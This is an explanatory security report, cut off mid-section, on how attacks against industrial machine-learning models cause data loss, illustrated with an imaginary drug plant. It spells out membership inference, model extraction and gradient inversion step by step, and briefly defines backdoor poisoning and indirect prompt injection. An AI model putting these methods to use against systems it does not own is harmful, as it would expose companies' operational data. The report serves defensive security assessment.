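# Attacks on industrial machine-learning models: how they cause loss of data and what security assurance should check

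## Industrial models, the data they hold and the ways data can be lost

Machine learning means fitting a mathematical model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Factories, power companies and process plants have used it for years, mostly for narrow jobs such as forecasting when a machine will fail or spotting abnormal readings. More recently they have added language models, which answer staff questions from manuals and logs. Most of these models were trained on company data, and nearly all of them process company data when in use. Someone who gains access to the model may therefore be able to read, falsify or destroy data they could not otherwise access.

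Much of that data begins in operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. OT once ran in isolation, on special hardware with proprietary protocols. Companies then connected it to their business networks and built it from standard computers, so it lost much of the protection that isolation had given it. This history comes from the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose documents set much of the vocabulary in this field.

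*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what industrial models do. A manufacturer of disposable gas lighters replaced manual inspection with cameras and an image model that finds misaligned parts and surface cracks as the lighters pass. Another model learned from three years of current, oil level, pressure, motor speed and temperature readings from industrial presses, and predicted breakdowns up to a month ahead. In a hypothetical example for language models, a factory's technicians have described the same pump fault in different words across five years of maintenance logs, and the model recognises the descriptions as related.

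The lighter and press models are predictive AI, which outputs a class or a number, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. In March 2025, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues judged that predictive systems still dominated industrial use but that generative ones were on the rise. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

### From the sensor to the office

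Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue Model, which sorts them into levels by their distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses the model to show where AI is used. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published this guidance in December 2025.

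| Purdue level | What is there | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as pumps and heaters | Little by itself; the devices produce data for training models elsewhere |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that read sensors and command actuators | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and control systems for one process or line | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
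| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian (the plant's database of readings and events) and production management systems | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and agents support workflows; other models analyse plant and office data together |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where CISA and its partners say they may work on data exported from the plant. Security controls on the OT network don't protect data that has already left it. Predictive models don't keep all their data near the machines either. Chigullapally and colleagues describe a common layout in which small computers near the equipment handle urgent decisions, a middle layer does further processing, and a cloud service stores the large datasets and runs the heavy analysis.

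Eastmoor, an imaginary plant used here as an example, makes active ingredients for medicines and uses three models. The company that sells Eastmoor its compressors also supplied its failure forecaster. The supplier trained the forecaster on records from forty customer sites, some of them belonging to Eastmoor's competitors, and gave every customer a copy. The forecaster runs at level 3 on readings from the historian. An anomaly detector at level 2 monitors temperatures, pressures and flows in the reactors and raises an alarm when the pattern departs from normal. On the office network, a language-model assistant answers technicians' questions using manuals, drawings and old work orders.

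### What there is to lose

A historian database like Eastmoor's can record sensor readings, the commands that controllers send, the actions of actuators, and the changes that operators make at their screens, according to *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020). Staff use this data to review past production and look for better settings, but an intruder can use it to learn how the plant works. Damaging equipment in a planned way requires a nearly complete understanding of the process, and Cary and Cebul report that past attackers spent as long as seven months inside a target before they struck. They forecast that advanced attackers would train models on stolen historian data and rehearse on those models, so that fewer attacks would fail. That forecast is a reason to treat old sensor readings as valuable to attackers.

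Eastmoor also has engineering drawings and control logic, the program that determines what a controller does. It keeps recipes (the quantities, temperatures and times for each product) and maintenance records, which show which machines fail and how the company repairs them. Training a model creates another target, because someone first has to gather the data in one place. CISA and its partners point out that this central store helps an attacker plan a more precise attack on the equipment.

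The agencies sort plant data mainly by how long they stay useful. Engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams, equipment lists, logic diagrams and safety documents, have lasting value. Ephemeral OT data are measurements such as voltage, temperature, pressure and flow. The distinction comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles of operational technology cyber security* of October 2024, which gives the example of knowing that address 1250 on a network is a circuit breaker. Such a fact is unlikely to change in five years and may hold for twenty or more. A pressure reading becomes outdated much sooner, although a series of readings can still show what a company or its customers are doing.

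Training a model disrupts this sorting. According to the December 2025 guidance, when a plant trains or updates a model on its readings, the model may retain them in statistical form, or leave them open to access, for longer than they would otherwise last. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples. The parameters of Eastmoor's finished forecaster therefore depend on last March's pressures, even though the model contains no table of them. If the dependence is strong enough, someone who studies the model can learn something about those pressures. A reading that would have lost its value within weeks can then stay exposed for as long as anyone keeps the model file.

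The agencies say only that the effect "may" occur and give no figure for it, so how much a particular model retains has to be measured. Eastmoor has reason to ask how much its model retains, because traces of its operating pattern could be in a file that thirty-nine other sites also hold. CISA and its partners note that operators may not want vendors to train models on their operational data at all.

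The model itself is also company data. A competitor who copies it saves the cost of building it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that stealing a model is often a step towards stronger attacks, which require knowledge of the model's parameters.

A thief may not need to go near the plant to get any of this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that intruders frequently find all the OT data they need outside the protected OT systems. It suggests that owners ask whether vendors, consultants and insurers hold copies, and whether engineers have left files in email, on laptops or in the cloud. Eastmoor's assistant adds another place to check, because its document store brings together papers once held by several departments and makes them searchable.

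### Disclosure, corruption and destruction

Data loss can mean disclosure, corruption or destruction. Disclosure means that someone obtains the data without permission. Corruption means that someone changes or falsifies the data, so that they are no longer reliable. Destruction means that the owner loses access to the data, temporarily or permanently.

Disclosure is the easiest kind of data loss to miss because the owner still has the data. The Record, a security news site, reported that intruders at a Massachusetts utility sought operating procedures and the spatial layout of the grid. Dragos, a company that sells OT security, says that in 2025 a group it calls Azurite took network diagrams, alarm data and process information from engineers' workstations. These intruders broke into ordinary computers, but a model could also expose data. At Eastmoor, a competitor with a copy of the forecaster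 might test whether Eastmoor's records were in the training data and what they contained.

The clearest recent case of destruction comes from Poland. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least thirty wind and solar farms and wiped computers that ran operator screens at some of them, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them. The attackers also tried to wipe machines at a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers, after stealing information about its operations for months, so the campaign combined disclosure with destruction. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds that a second heat and power plant was also a target that month.

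Ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key, can cause the temporary kind of destruction. *Launched*, Dragos's summary of its yearly review, describes gangs that encrypt the servers that run control software. Operators can then no longer monitor equipment that still works.

Corruption is a less obvious form of data loss because every file is still there, but the data may no longer be usable for its purpose. For example, Eastmoor's quality staff decide whether to release a batch of medicine by checking its batch record, the document that shows how the factory made it. Suppose an intruder has altered some of the reactor temperatures in the record, and nobody can establish which. The record is still complete and legible, but staff can no longer rely on it for that decision. Eastmoor must find independent evidence of what happened in the reactor or discard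 the batch.

Medicines regulators take a similar view of records. According to GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide* (GMP is good manufacturing practice), the European Commission's draft revision of its documentation rules places the accuracy and integrity of documents alongside their availability and legibility. A companion draft on AI, Annex 22, covers machine-learning models in critical uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft is also available from PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates. It was still in development in mid-2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

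NIST says that operational technology (OT) security usually ranks integrity and availability above confidentiality, and safety above all three. Its list of possible incidents includes false information sent to operators, either to hide a change or to provoke a harmful response. Corruption can also make a temporary loss of data permanent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks whether, after a ransomware attack, anyone can trust backups made while the intruder was already on the network, or be sure that the intruder only encrypted the files.

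### What the attacker can reach

The attacks a model faces depend on which part of it an attacker can access. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and give each attack a name and a number. The table groups these attacks under five kinds of access, with Eastmoor as the example. The numbers in the table are the last three digits of NIST's identifiers, which all begin with "NISTAML".

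| Attacker can reach | Example at Eastmoor | NIST's names for the main attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | An outsider sends readings to the forecaster and collects its predictions | Membership inference (033), reconstruction (032), property inference (034), model extraction (031); for language models, prompt injection by the user (018) |
| Inputs | An intruder alters readings on their way to the anomaly detector, or adds text to a manual that the assistant will read | Evasion (022), indirect prompt injection (015) |
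| Training data | One of the forty sites submits false failure records | Data poisoning (013), targeted poisoning (024), backdoor poisoning (023) |
| Parameters | A supplier's employee changes the model file before delivery | Model poisoning (011, 026 and 051, depending on the goal and route) |
| Surrounding software | An intruder changes the training code or a library it uses | Backdoor poisoning (023); ordinary break-ins fall outside the taxonomy |

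Membership inference determines whether a given record, or a given site's records, were in the training data. Reconstruction, which many researchers call model inversion, recovers features of the training data. Property inference reveals something about the training data as a whole, and model extraction copies the model's behaviour or parameters. Evasion alters an input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Poisoning tampers with training so that the model learns something wrong. A backdoor is a form of poisoning whose effect stays hidden until a chosen pattern appears in the input, so the attacker usually needs access to both training data and inputs. Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model reads. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instructions in a document that the assistant will read, without interacting with the assistant directly.

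Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can query the model but knows little else about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and, under NIST's stricter definition, also knows its training data and design. Attacks between these two are gray-box. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks mainly a way to test a system against the worst case. White-box access to Eastmoor's forecaster is fairly ordinary, because every customer has the file.

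The attacker goals in NIST's taxonomy only partly match the three kinds of data loss. The goals are privacy compromises, integrity violations, availability breakdowns and, for generative models, misuse. "Privacy" here includes trade secrets and the model's own parameters, so a privacy compromise is nearly always a disclosure. The other goals describe harm to the model's service, and whether they cause data loss depends on how the plant uses the output. If an attacker makes the anomaly detector miss anomalies for an hour, that is an integrity violation by NIST's definition. It becomes data corruption when Eastmoor enters "no anomalies" in the batch record. An attack that only slows the forecaster down is an availability breakdown and may cause no data loss.

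The last row of the table marks the limit of the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, who leave conventional attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That limit is sensible for a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, but anyone assessing a plant has to cover platform attacks too, because an intruder who takes over the server behind Eastmoor's assistant can copy the whole document store without querying the model.

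## How a deployed model reveals its training data to people who query it

An outsider without access to a plant's servers may still be able to query one of its models. The outputs alone can show whether a particular record was in the training data, and sometimes part of what the record contained. Researchers have measured this on the kind of forecasting models that plants use, with data from electricity meters, buildings and medical monitors. They did not test machinery data, so any estimate for a model like Eastmoor's failure forecaster has to be extrapolated from other kinds of data.

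### Why models retain traces of single records

Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is on a batch of examples. By the end of training, the loss is usually lower on the training examples than on new examples of the same kind. If the gap is large, the model has overfit, meaning that its parameters reflect the quirks of its training examples as well as the general pattern. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) describe overfitting as a common cause of leakage, but not the only one, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, the paper that brought membership inference to machine learning.

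Unusual records leave the strongest traces in a model. A model learns to predict an ordinary discharge pressure from thousands of similar readings, so removing one of them changes almost nothing. But if Eastmoor's compressor once failed in a way that no other site has recorded, training can lower the loss on that record only by fitting the parameters to that one event. Researchers call this memorisation. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) note in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that theory suggests some memorisation may be necessary for the best accuracy on new data. Good engineering does not reliably remove it. In their tests on photographs, CIFAR-10 models were right on 90% of new images and ImageNet models on 65%, yet the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack at the strictest settings.

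### Membership inference, step by step

A model's low error on a record is weak evidence that the record was in its training data, because the record may be easy to predict. Shokri and colleagues addressed this problem with shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can compare its behaviour on those records with its behaviour on others.

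The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues applies this idea to one record at a time. Suppose a competitor has obtained a week of Eastmoor's compressor readings and wants to know whether the supplier trained the forecaster on them.

1. The competitor collects similar readings from other sites and trains many forecasters on random selections of them, adding the Eastmoor week to half of the selections.
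2. Each of these shadow forecasters predicts the Eastmoor week, and the competitor notes the error. One group of errors comes from models that had the week in training ("in"), the other from models that did not ("out").
3. The competitor fits a bell curve to each group, which takes only a mean and a variance.
4. The competitor runs the supplier's forecaster on the same week and notes its error, *e*.
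5. The competitor divides the height of the "in" curve at *e* by the height of the "out" curve:

Λ = p(*e* | in) / p(*e* | out)

A ratio well above 1 means the error is typical of models trained on that week. If the two curves are right, no other test based on that error catches more members for the same number of false alarms. Carlini and colleagues built the attack for classifiers and used the model's confidence in the right answer, rescaled to fit a bell curve. With a forecaster, the attacker can use the forecast error instead.

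The comparison has to be made separately for each record, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one record's "in" errors average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its "out" errors average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. An observed error of 2.5 then gives a ratio of about 3.7, which points to membership. For an uneventful week, the averages might be 2.4 and 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The same error then gives a ratio of 0.98, so the competitor can't tell whether that week was in the training data.

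### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

The attacker chooses how large the ratio must be before calling a record a member. A lenient threshold raises the true-positive rate, the share of real members the attack catches, but also the false-positive rate, the share of other records it wrongly flags. Researchers used to summarise an attack by its average accuracy. Shokri and colleagues reported a median accuracy of 94% against models they had trained on retail purchases with Google's cloud service, and 74% against those trained with Amazon's.

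An attack's average accuracy can hide the fact that it is useless. Carlini and colleagues tested the simplest method, which calls a record a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is low, on a CIFAR-10 model. It was right 60% of the time when half the records were members. But it was right on only 48% of the 1% of records with the lowest losses, which should have been the strongest evidence of membership. Many of those records had low losses simply because they were easy to classify. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in attacks on language models, which confuse easy non-members with hard members unless the attacker calibrates the threshold for each sample.

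An attacker usually wants to identify a few training records with almost complete certainty. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. By that measure, LiRA with 256 shadow models identified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images and the simple loss method identified none, although their average accuracies were fairly close (64% and 59%).

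### The tests on forecasting models

Most of this early work concerned classifiers. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on six types of forecasting model trained on brain and heart recordings. The results varied greatly by model type. On the heart data, at a 1% false-positive rate, the best attack identified 99% of the training records of PatchTST, a model with about three million parameters, and 3% of those of DLinear, a linear model with about 800. However, the attacker already had a sample of the real training data, which made the attack easier.

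Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test so far in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*. They used two public datasets, one of electroencephalogram (EEG) brain recordings and one of electricity consumption in Portugal. They drew 100 people or customers at a time from each dataset. Of these, 20 supplied the training data, 20 were used for validation, 20 were outsiders whom the attack should not flag, and 40 were for the attacker's use. They cut each series of 15,000 readings into overlapping windows of 100 past values and the next 20 to predict, which gives 14,881 windows per customer.

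They attacked an LSTM, an established type of neural network that processes a series one step at a time, and N-HiTS, a newer design that combines forecasts at several time scales. They stopped training when accuracy on the validation data stopped improving, which limits overfitting and makes the models harder to attack. They tested LiRA with various measures of forecast error, a related likelihood test called RMIA, and a new attack in which a neural network compares forecasts with true values and estimates membership. Every attack except an older baseline used 64 shadow models.

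A record-level attack tests one window of data. A user-level attack tests all of one customer's windows together and multiplies their scores, which combines thousands of weak signals. They also gave the attacker two levels of resources. In the "online" setting, the shadow models trained on random halves of the customers under test, while in the "offline" setting they trained only on the forty other customers. The table gives the best result from any attack in each case, averaged over five runs.

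| Data and model | One window, online | One window, offline | Whole customer, online | Whole customer, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, N-HiTS | 23.3% | 2.4% | 100% | 42% |
| EEG, LSTM | 3.8% | 2.1% | 41% | 19% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 6.7% | 0.9% | 73% | 13% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 4.8% | 1.3% | 38% | 9% |

*True-positive rates; the false-positive rate is 0.1% for windows and zero for whole customers.*

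The whole-customer figures are the alarming ones, but they need careful interpretation. Each run included only twenty outsiders, so "zero false positives" means that none of those twenty scored as high as the customers the attack flagged. The real false-positive rate could still be several per cent. Results also varied between runs, and the 73% for electricity has a standard deviation of about 20 points. Even so, the gap between the columns is too large to be noise. Against N-HiTS, LiRA identified about 7% of single EEG windows but all of the people in every run. A supplier who tested only single records would badly underestimate how much the model reveals about a customer.

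Many of the electricity customers that Johansson and colleagues call households were probably businesses. The researchers added four quarter-hourly kilowatt readings to get each hourly figure and dropped customers whose hourly figures averaged below 200. The smallest remaining customer therefore drew around 50 kilowatts on average, far more than a home uses. If many were businesses, the data is closer to a factory's than the word "households" suggests.

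Further runs varied one condition at a time. On the electricity data, with horizons from 5 to 80 steps, longer forecasts generally leaked more about single windows. For whole customers, the neural-network attack kept improving as the horizon grew, while LiRA peaked at around 20 steps. A longer forecast gives the attacker more predicted values to compare with the true ones, so a model that returns only a probability of failure may well leak less per query than one that returns a full curve.

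Attacks on both windows and customers became less successful as the number of customers in the training data rose from 10 to 20 to 40. Eastmoor's forecaster was trained on 40 sites, the same number as in the largest run, so it is probably safer than the table implies, although 40 is still a small number. In a last experiment, on EEG data, the attack still worked well when the attacker held only a small fraction of each person's recordings.

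### What this would mean for one factory

For a factory, the equivalent of a user-level attack tests whether one site's history was used to train a shared model. A competitor who ran this test on the forecaster from Eastmoor's compressor supplier could learn that Eastmoor has that supplier's compressors and has shared their failure records. This may already be known. The test could also confirm that a leaked file of "Eastmoor readings" is genuine, which matters more to someone planning production or an attack based on it. Membership is more sensitive in smart metering, where *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) counts even confirming that a customer is in the dataset as a breach.

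The competitor must already have some of Eastmoor's readings. It can add them to shadow models, as in the online setting, but would rarely also have the data of every other candidate site. A realistic attacker therefore falls between the two settings, which for N-HiTS on electricity data is a wide range, from 13% to 73% of customers.

Hiding part of a model's output gives limited protection. One common defence is to return only a class label, without a confidence score. But attacks have come to need less information, and some now work from labels alone, according to the review of earlier work in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026). The operator of a forecasting model can't hide much anyway, because the forecast is the product and anyone who knows what really happened can calculate the error.

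No one in these studies attacked a predictive-maintenance or fault-diagnosis model, and Johansson and colleagues list sensor data from connected devices among the domains that still need testing. Machine faults are rare and often peculiar to one site, which should make them easier to memorise. But a compressor running steadily produces much the same readings everywhere, which should have the opposite effect. Measurements are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

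### Recovering the contents of the data

Unlike membership inference, model inversion can tell attackers about data they do not already have. In one form, the attacker starts with an arbitrary input, checks the model's score for a class such as "bearing failure", and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the score. An attacker who has the model file can calculate the best change directly from the parameters. The result is a typical example of the class. Shokri and colleagues stress that it is not an actual training record, and that any accurate model reveals such general facts about a population, regardless of which members were in the training data.

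That is much less reassuring for a factory than for a hospital patient. Eastmoor trained its anomaly detector on data from its own reactors, so those reactors are the "population". A pattern of temperatures and pressures that the detector rates as perfectly normal may be close to Eastmoor's recipe.

In another form of inversion, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to fill in the rest. *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models* (Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau, 2026) tests this attack on models that fill gaps in electricity meter readings. The researchers took a month of half-hourly readings from London customers, hid twelve hours, had the model fill the gap, and looked for consumption peaks in the result. For comparison, they gave the same task to a model of the same design trained on other customers' data.

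Comparing the models with their twins helps distinguish memorisation from good guessing. Models trained on the customers' data recovered 87% to 92% of the hidden peaks to within an hour, and 75% to 80% of the peaks they produced were real. The twins, trained without those customers, recovered 48% to 57%, and 40% to 45% of the peaks they produced were real. The gaps are large, but the test favoured the attacker, who already knew the other 29 and a half days. Taleb and colleagues also tested only series that their membership attack had successfully identified.

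#### Memorised text

Language models can reproduce training data word for word. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from probabilities that depend on the text so far. Training on a document makes each of its tokens more probable after the ones before it. If the document is unusual or appears many times, its exact wording can become the most probable continuation. To extract such text, an attacker types a plausible opening, collects many continuations and keeps those that score highest on a membership test. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated prompting can make language models reproduce training samples directly.

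When a company fine-tunes a language model, that is, continues its training on company documents, the model may reveal text from those documents to people who query it. If the company started with an open model, an attacker can download the original and compare the two. A phrase such as a valve number and its set point very likely came from the company if the original model gives it a low probability and the fine-tuned model gives it a probability close to one.

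Taleb and colleagues measured how much such a reference helps an attacker, using meter readings rather than text. At a 10% false-positive rate, their membership attack on one type of model identified 26% of the training series when the target was trained from scratch on private data, and 75% when it was fine-tuned from a model the attacker also had. A company would have to test its own language model to know whether the effect is as strong for work orders. Eastmoor's assistant looks documents up when it answers, so this attack applies only if Eastmoor also fine-tunes the underlying model on them.

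#### Copying the model itself

An attacker can extract a simple model using school algebra. A linear forecaster that turns 100 past readings into a forecast has one fixed weight for each pair of reading and predicted value, plus a constant for each predicted value. An input of all zeros reveals the constants. Another 100 inputs, each with a single 1 among the zeros, reveal the weights one reading at a time. After 101 queries the attacker has an exact copy, provided the service accepts such unusual inputs and doesn't round its answers.

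Neural networks take more work to copy, and the copy is usually approximate. The attacker sends many realistic inputs, records the outputs and trains a new model on the pairs. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small number of models to imitate the target closely and used them for membership inference in place of the usual hundreds of shadow models. Their attack outperformed earlier ones while using less than 5% of their computation. A copy also lets the attacker experiment without leaving entries in the owner's query log.

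An attacker doesn't need to extract Eastmoor's forecaster by querying it, because the supplier gives every customer the model file. If the supplier moved the model to a cloud service to protect it, the security assessment would need to measure how many queries it takes to make a good copy.

### Is membership worth knowing?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that researchers have overstated the threat of membership inference. An attacker who learns that a record was in the training data has not obtained any new record. They argue that the attacker can infer a secret from membership with certainty only if the training data cover an entire population, since otherwise the real member might be someone else with the same known features. But if the data cover everyone, learning that a particular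 person is a member reveals nothing new.

They also object that a low false-positive rate can mislead when members are rare. If a fraction *p* of the candidate records are members, the share of flagged records that really are members is

precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. They set *p* at 10% and demand a precision of at least 95%. The best single-window attack on the electricity data, with rates of 6.7% and 0.1%, comes out at 88% and fails. The best one on EEG data reaches 96% and passes. The 75% that Taleb and colleagues achieved came with a 10% false-positive rate, so the precision is about 45%, and most of the flagged series would be false alarms.

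This is a good argument against reading too much into a membership score for personal data, where a person can plausibly deny being in the dataset, but it is weaker for industrial data. A competitor can use an inference that is right nine times in ten, even if it wouldn't stand up to denial. The prior probability of membership is also different, because a supplier's customers are often known or easy to guess. Jebreel and colleagues class any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, but the forecasting models in these tests are small, and Du and colleagues have sharply reduced the computation needed.

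The main reply is that membership scores show where a model has memorised something. Taleb and colleagues scored each series on the part the attacker could see, then tried to recover peaks from the hidden part. In the top-scoring quarter of series, the share of recovered peaks that were real was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than across all series. The scores predicted how far the attacker could trust the recovered peaks, but not how many of the real peaks the attack would find. Carlini and colleagues likewise treat membership tests as the foundation of attacks that extract training data, because these attacks must pick out true records from many candidates.

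For most plants, a membership result is a small loss in itself and is mainly useful as a warning that the same model may leak more. A supplier can run the attacks before release to check for this.

### Differential privacy and the limit it sets

Testing shows only what today's attacks can do. Differential privacy limits what any attack can do, however much else the attacker knows. It treats training as a random procedure *M* and compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in a single record. In the definition given by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

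P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds of any outcome, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Smaller values mean stronger protection.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let *D* contain the record and *D*′ lack it, and let *S* be all the trained models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

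TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The same reasoning applied to the answer "not a member", with the two datasets swapped, gives a second limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR)

The lower of the two applies. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) combines them in one formula for the minimum share of members that an attacker must miss. Both hold even for an attacker who has the model file, because the definition covers everything training produces.

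At a false-positive rate of 1%, with δ small enough to ignore, the limits work out as follows.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 1 the attacker does little better than chance. At ε = 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although a particular attack may still do badly in practice. The guarantee also limits precision, the measure Jebreel and colleagues care about. If one candidate in ten is a member and δ is negligible, no attack on a model with ε = 1 can be right about more than 23% of the records it flags.

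#### Protecting a record or protecting a site

The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps each training example's influence on each parameter update and then adds random noise. The guarantee covers one example, which for a forecaster is one window. With the windows Johansson and colleagues use, a single hourly reading can appear in 120 examples. Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*, point out that the standard calculation therefore underestimates how much a reading can leak. They derive corrected guarantees for a short stretch of a series, such as a hospital stay of up to 14 days, and for a set number of scattered readings from one individual.

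A factory would want protection for its entire history. In theory, a guarantee for single windows extends to many, because the windows can be swapped one at a time, but with δ at zero each swap multiplies the limit by e^ε. For 14,881 windows and ε = 1, the factor is e^14,881, which is so large that the guarantee gives no practical protection. To protect a site, the supplier has to cap the site's whole contribution and mask it with noise, so that the finished model would be much the same without that site's data, which is hard to achieve when the site is one of only forty.

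Johansson and colleagues tested the weaker kind of protection by training N-HiTS on the electricity data with DP-SGD and attacking single windows at a 0.1% false-positive rate. With the most noise, the best attack's true-positive rate fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, and the model's average forecast error rose by 19%. Capping each example's influence without adding noise lowered the rate to 5.7% and reduced accuracy by less than 4%. They report the amount of noise but no ε, so these results can't be matched to the table above. They did not test protection for whole customers.

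A supplier who advertises "differential privacy" may therefore mean a guarantee that covers only one window, one day or one site. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), which NIST published in March 2025, gives buyers guidance on judging such claims. Eastmoor should ask its supplier for ε, δ and the unit they protect, and should ask how much less warning of a compressor failure the protected model gives.

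## How data leaks while a model is being trained or adapted

Eastmoor's supplier built its forecaster from records collected at forty sites. It could train the next version with federated learning, which leaves the raw readings in each plant's historian. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them.

Companies have good reasons to train models together without pooling their raw industrial data. In *Contrastive Learning for Privacy Enhancements in Industrial Internet of Things*, Liu, Machacy and Kuniyilh (2026) name confidentiality agreements, intellectual property and limits on cross-border transfers among the obstacles to pooling. Even a factory's energy meter readings can reveal its machine cycles and production volume. They also warn that the model updates companies share instead can leak the same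 information as the raw data.

### What the server receives in each round

1. The server sends the current model to the sites.
2. Each site runs the model on a batch of its own records and computes the gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased.
3. Each site sends the server its gradient, or trains for several steps and sends the total change in its parameters.
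4. The server averages what it has received, updates the model and starts the next round.

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) point out in *GUIDE* that encrypting the connection keeps outsiders from reading these updates, but the server can still read each site's update. The server also knows the model, and they assume that it knows the batch size, the learning rate and the number of local steps. Researchers call a server "honest-but-curious" if it follows the protocol but studies what it receives, and "malicious" if it changes the model to extract more. In Eastmoor's case, the attacker behind either kind of server could be the supplier, one of its employees or an intruder on the supplier's systems.

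### Recovering a record by division

Consider one unit in the first layer of a network. It multiplies each reading by a weight and adds a constant, the bias:

*h* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*

Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with *h*. The gradient for each weight is then δ times the reading that the weight multiplies, and the gradient for the bias is δ itself. Dividing one by the other cancels δ and leaves the reading. If δ is 0.02, the server can do this:

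| Reading | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight ÷ bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.44 | 0.02 | 72 °C |
| Pressure | 0.062 | 0.02 | 3.1 bar |
| Motor speed | 29.6 | 0.02 | 1,480 rpm |

The result is exact and doesn't depend on overfitting. If engineers rescale the readings before training, as they usually do, the server gets the rescaled values and needs the scaling factors to convert them back. Sending new parameters instead of gradients makes no difference after a single step, because the learning rate multiplies both changes and cancels too.

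Records are harder to recover from a batch. Suppose a second record of 64 °C, 2.7 bar and 1,200 rpm has a δ of 0.03. The site adds the two gradients together, and the same division gives 67.2 °C, 2.86 bar and 1,312 rpm. This is a weighted average of the two records, which looks like an ordinary reading even though the compressor never produced it.

Depth is the other obstacle. Division recovers the input to a layer, which is the raw record only if the layer comes first. For other networks, attackers usually search for data that would have produced the gradient *g* they received:

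minimise over *x*, *y*:  distance( ∇L(*x*, *y*), *g* )

Here *x* is a guess at the record, *y* is a guess at its label, and ∇L(*x*, *y*) is the gradient the model produces for that guess. In gradient inversion, the attacker starts from random values, then repeatedly computes the guess's gradient, compares it with *g* and adjusts the guess to bring the two gradients closer, typically thousands of times. For images, attackers often add a penalty for grainy results.

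Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, prove that, for a simplified version of this search, the limit on the error grows with the square root of the batch size and of the image resolution. They also find that the search works less well when sites train for several steps before reporting, when the model is already well trained, and when many records in a batch share a label. Nearly all of a compressor's records are labelled "healthy", so the last condition may protect plants more than most other users.

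### How often the search succeeds

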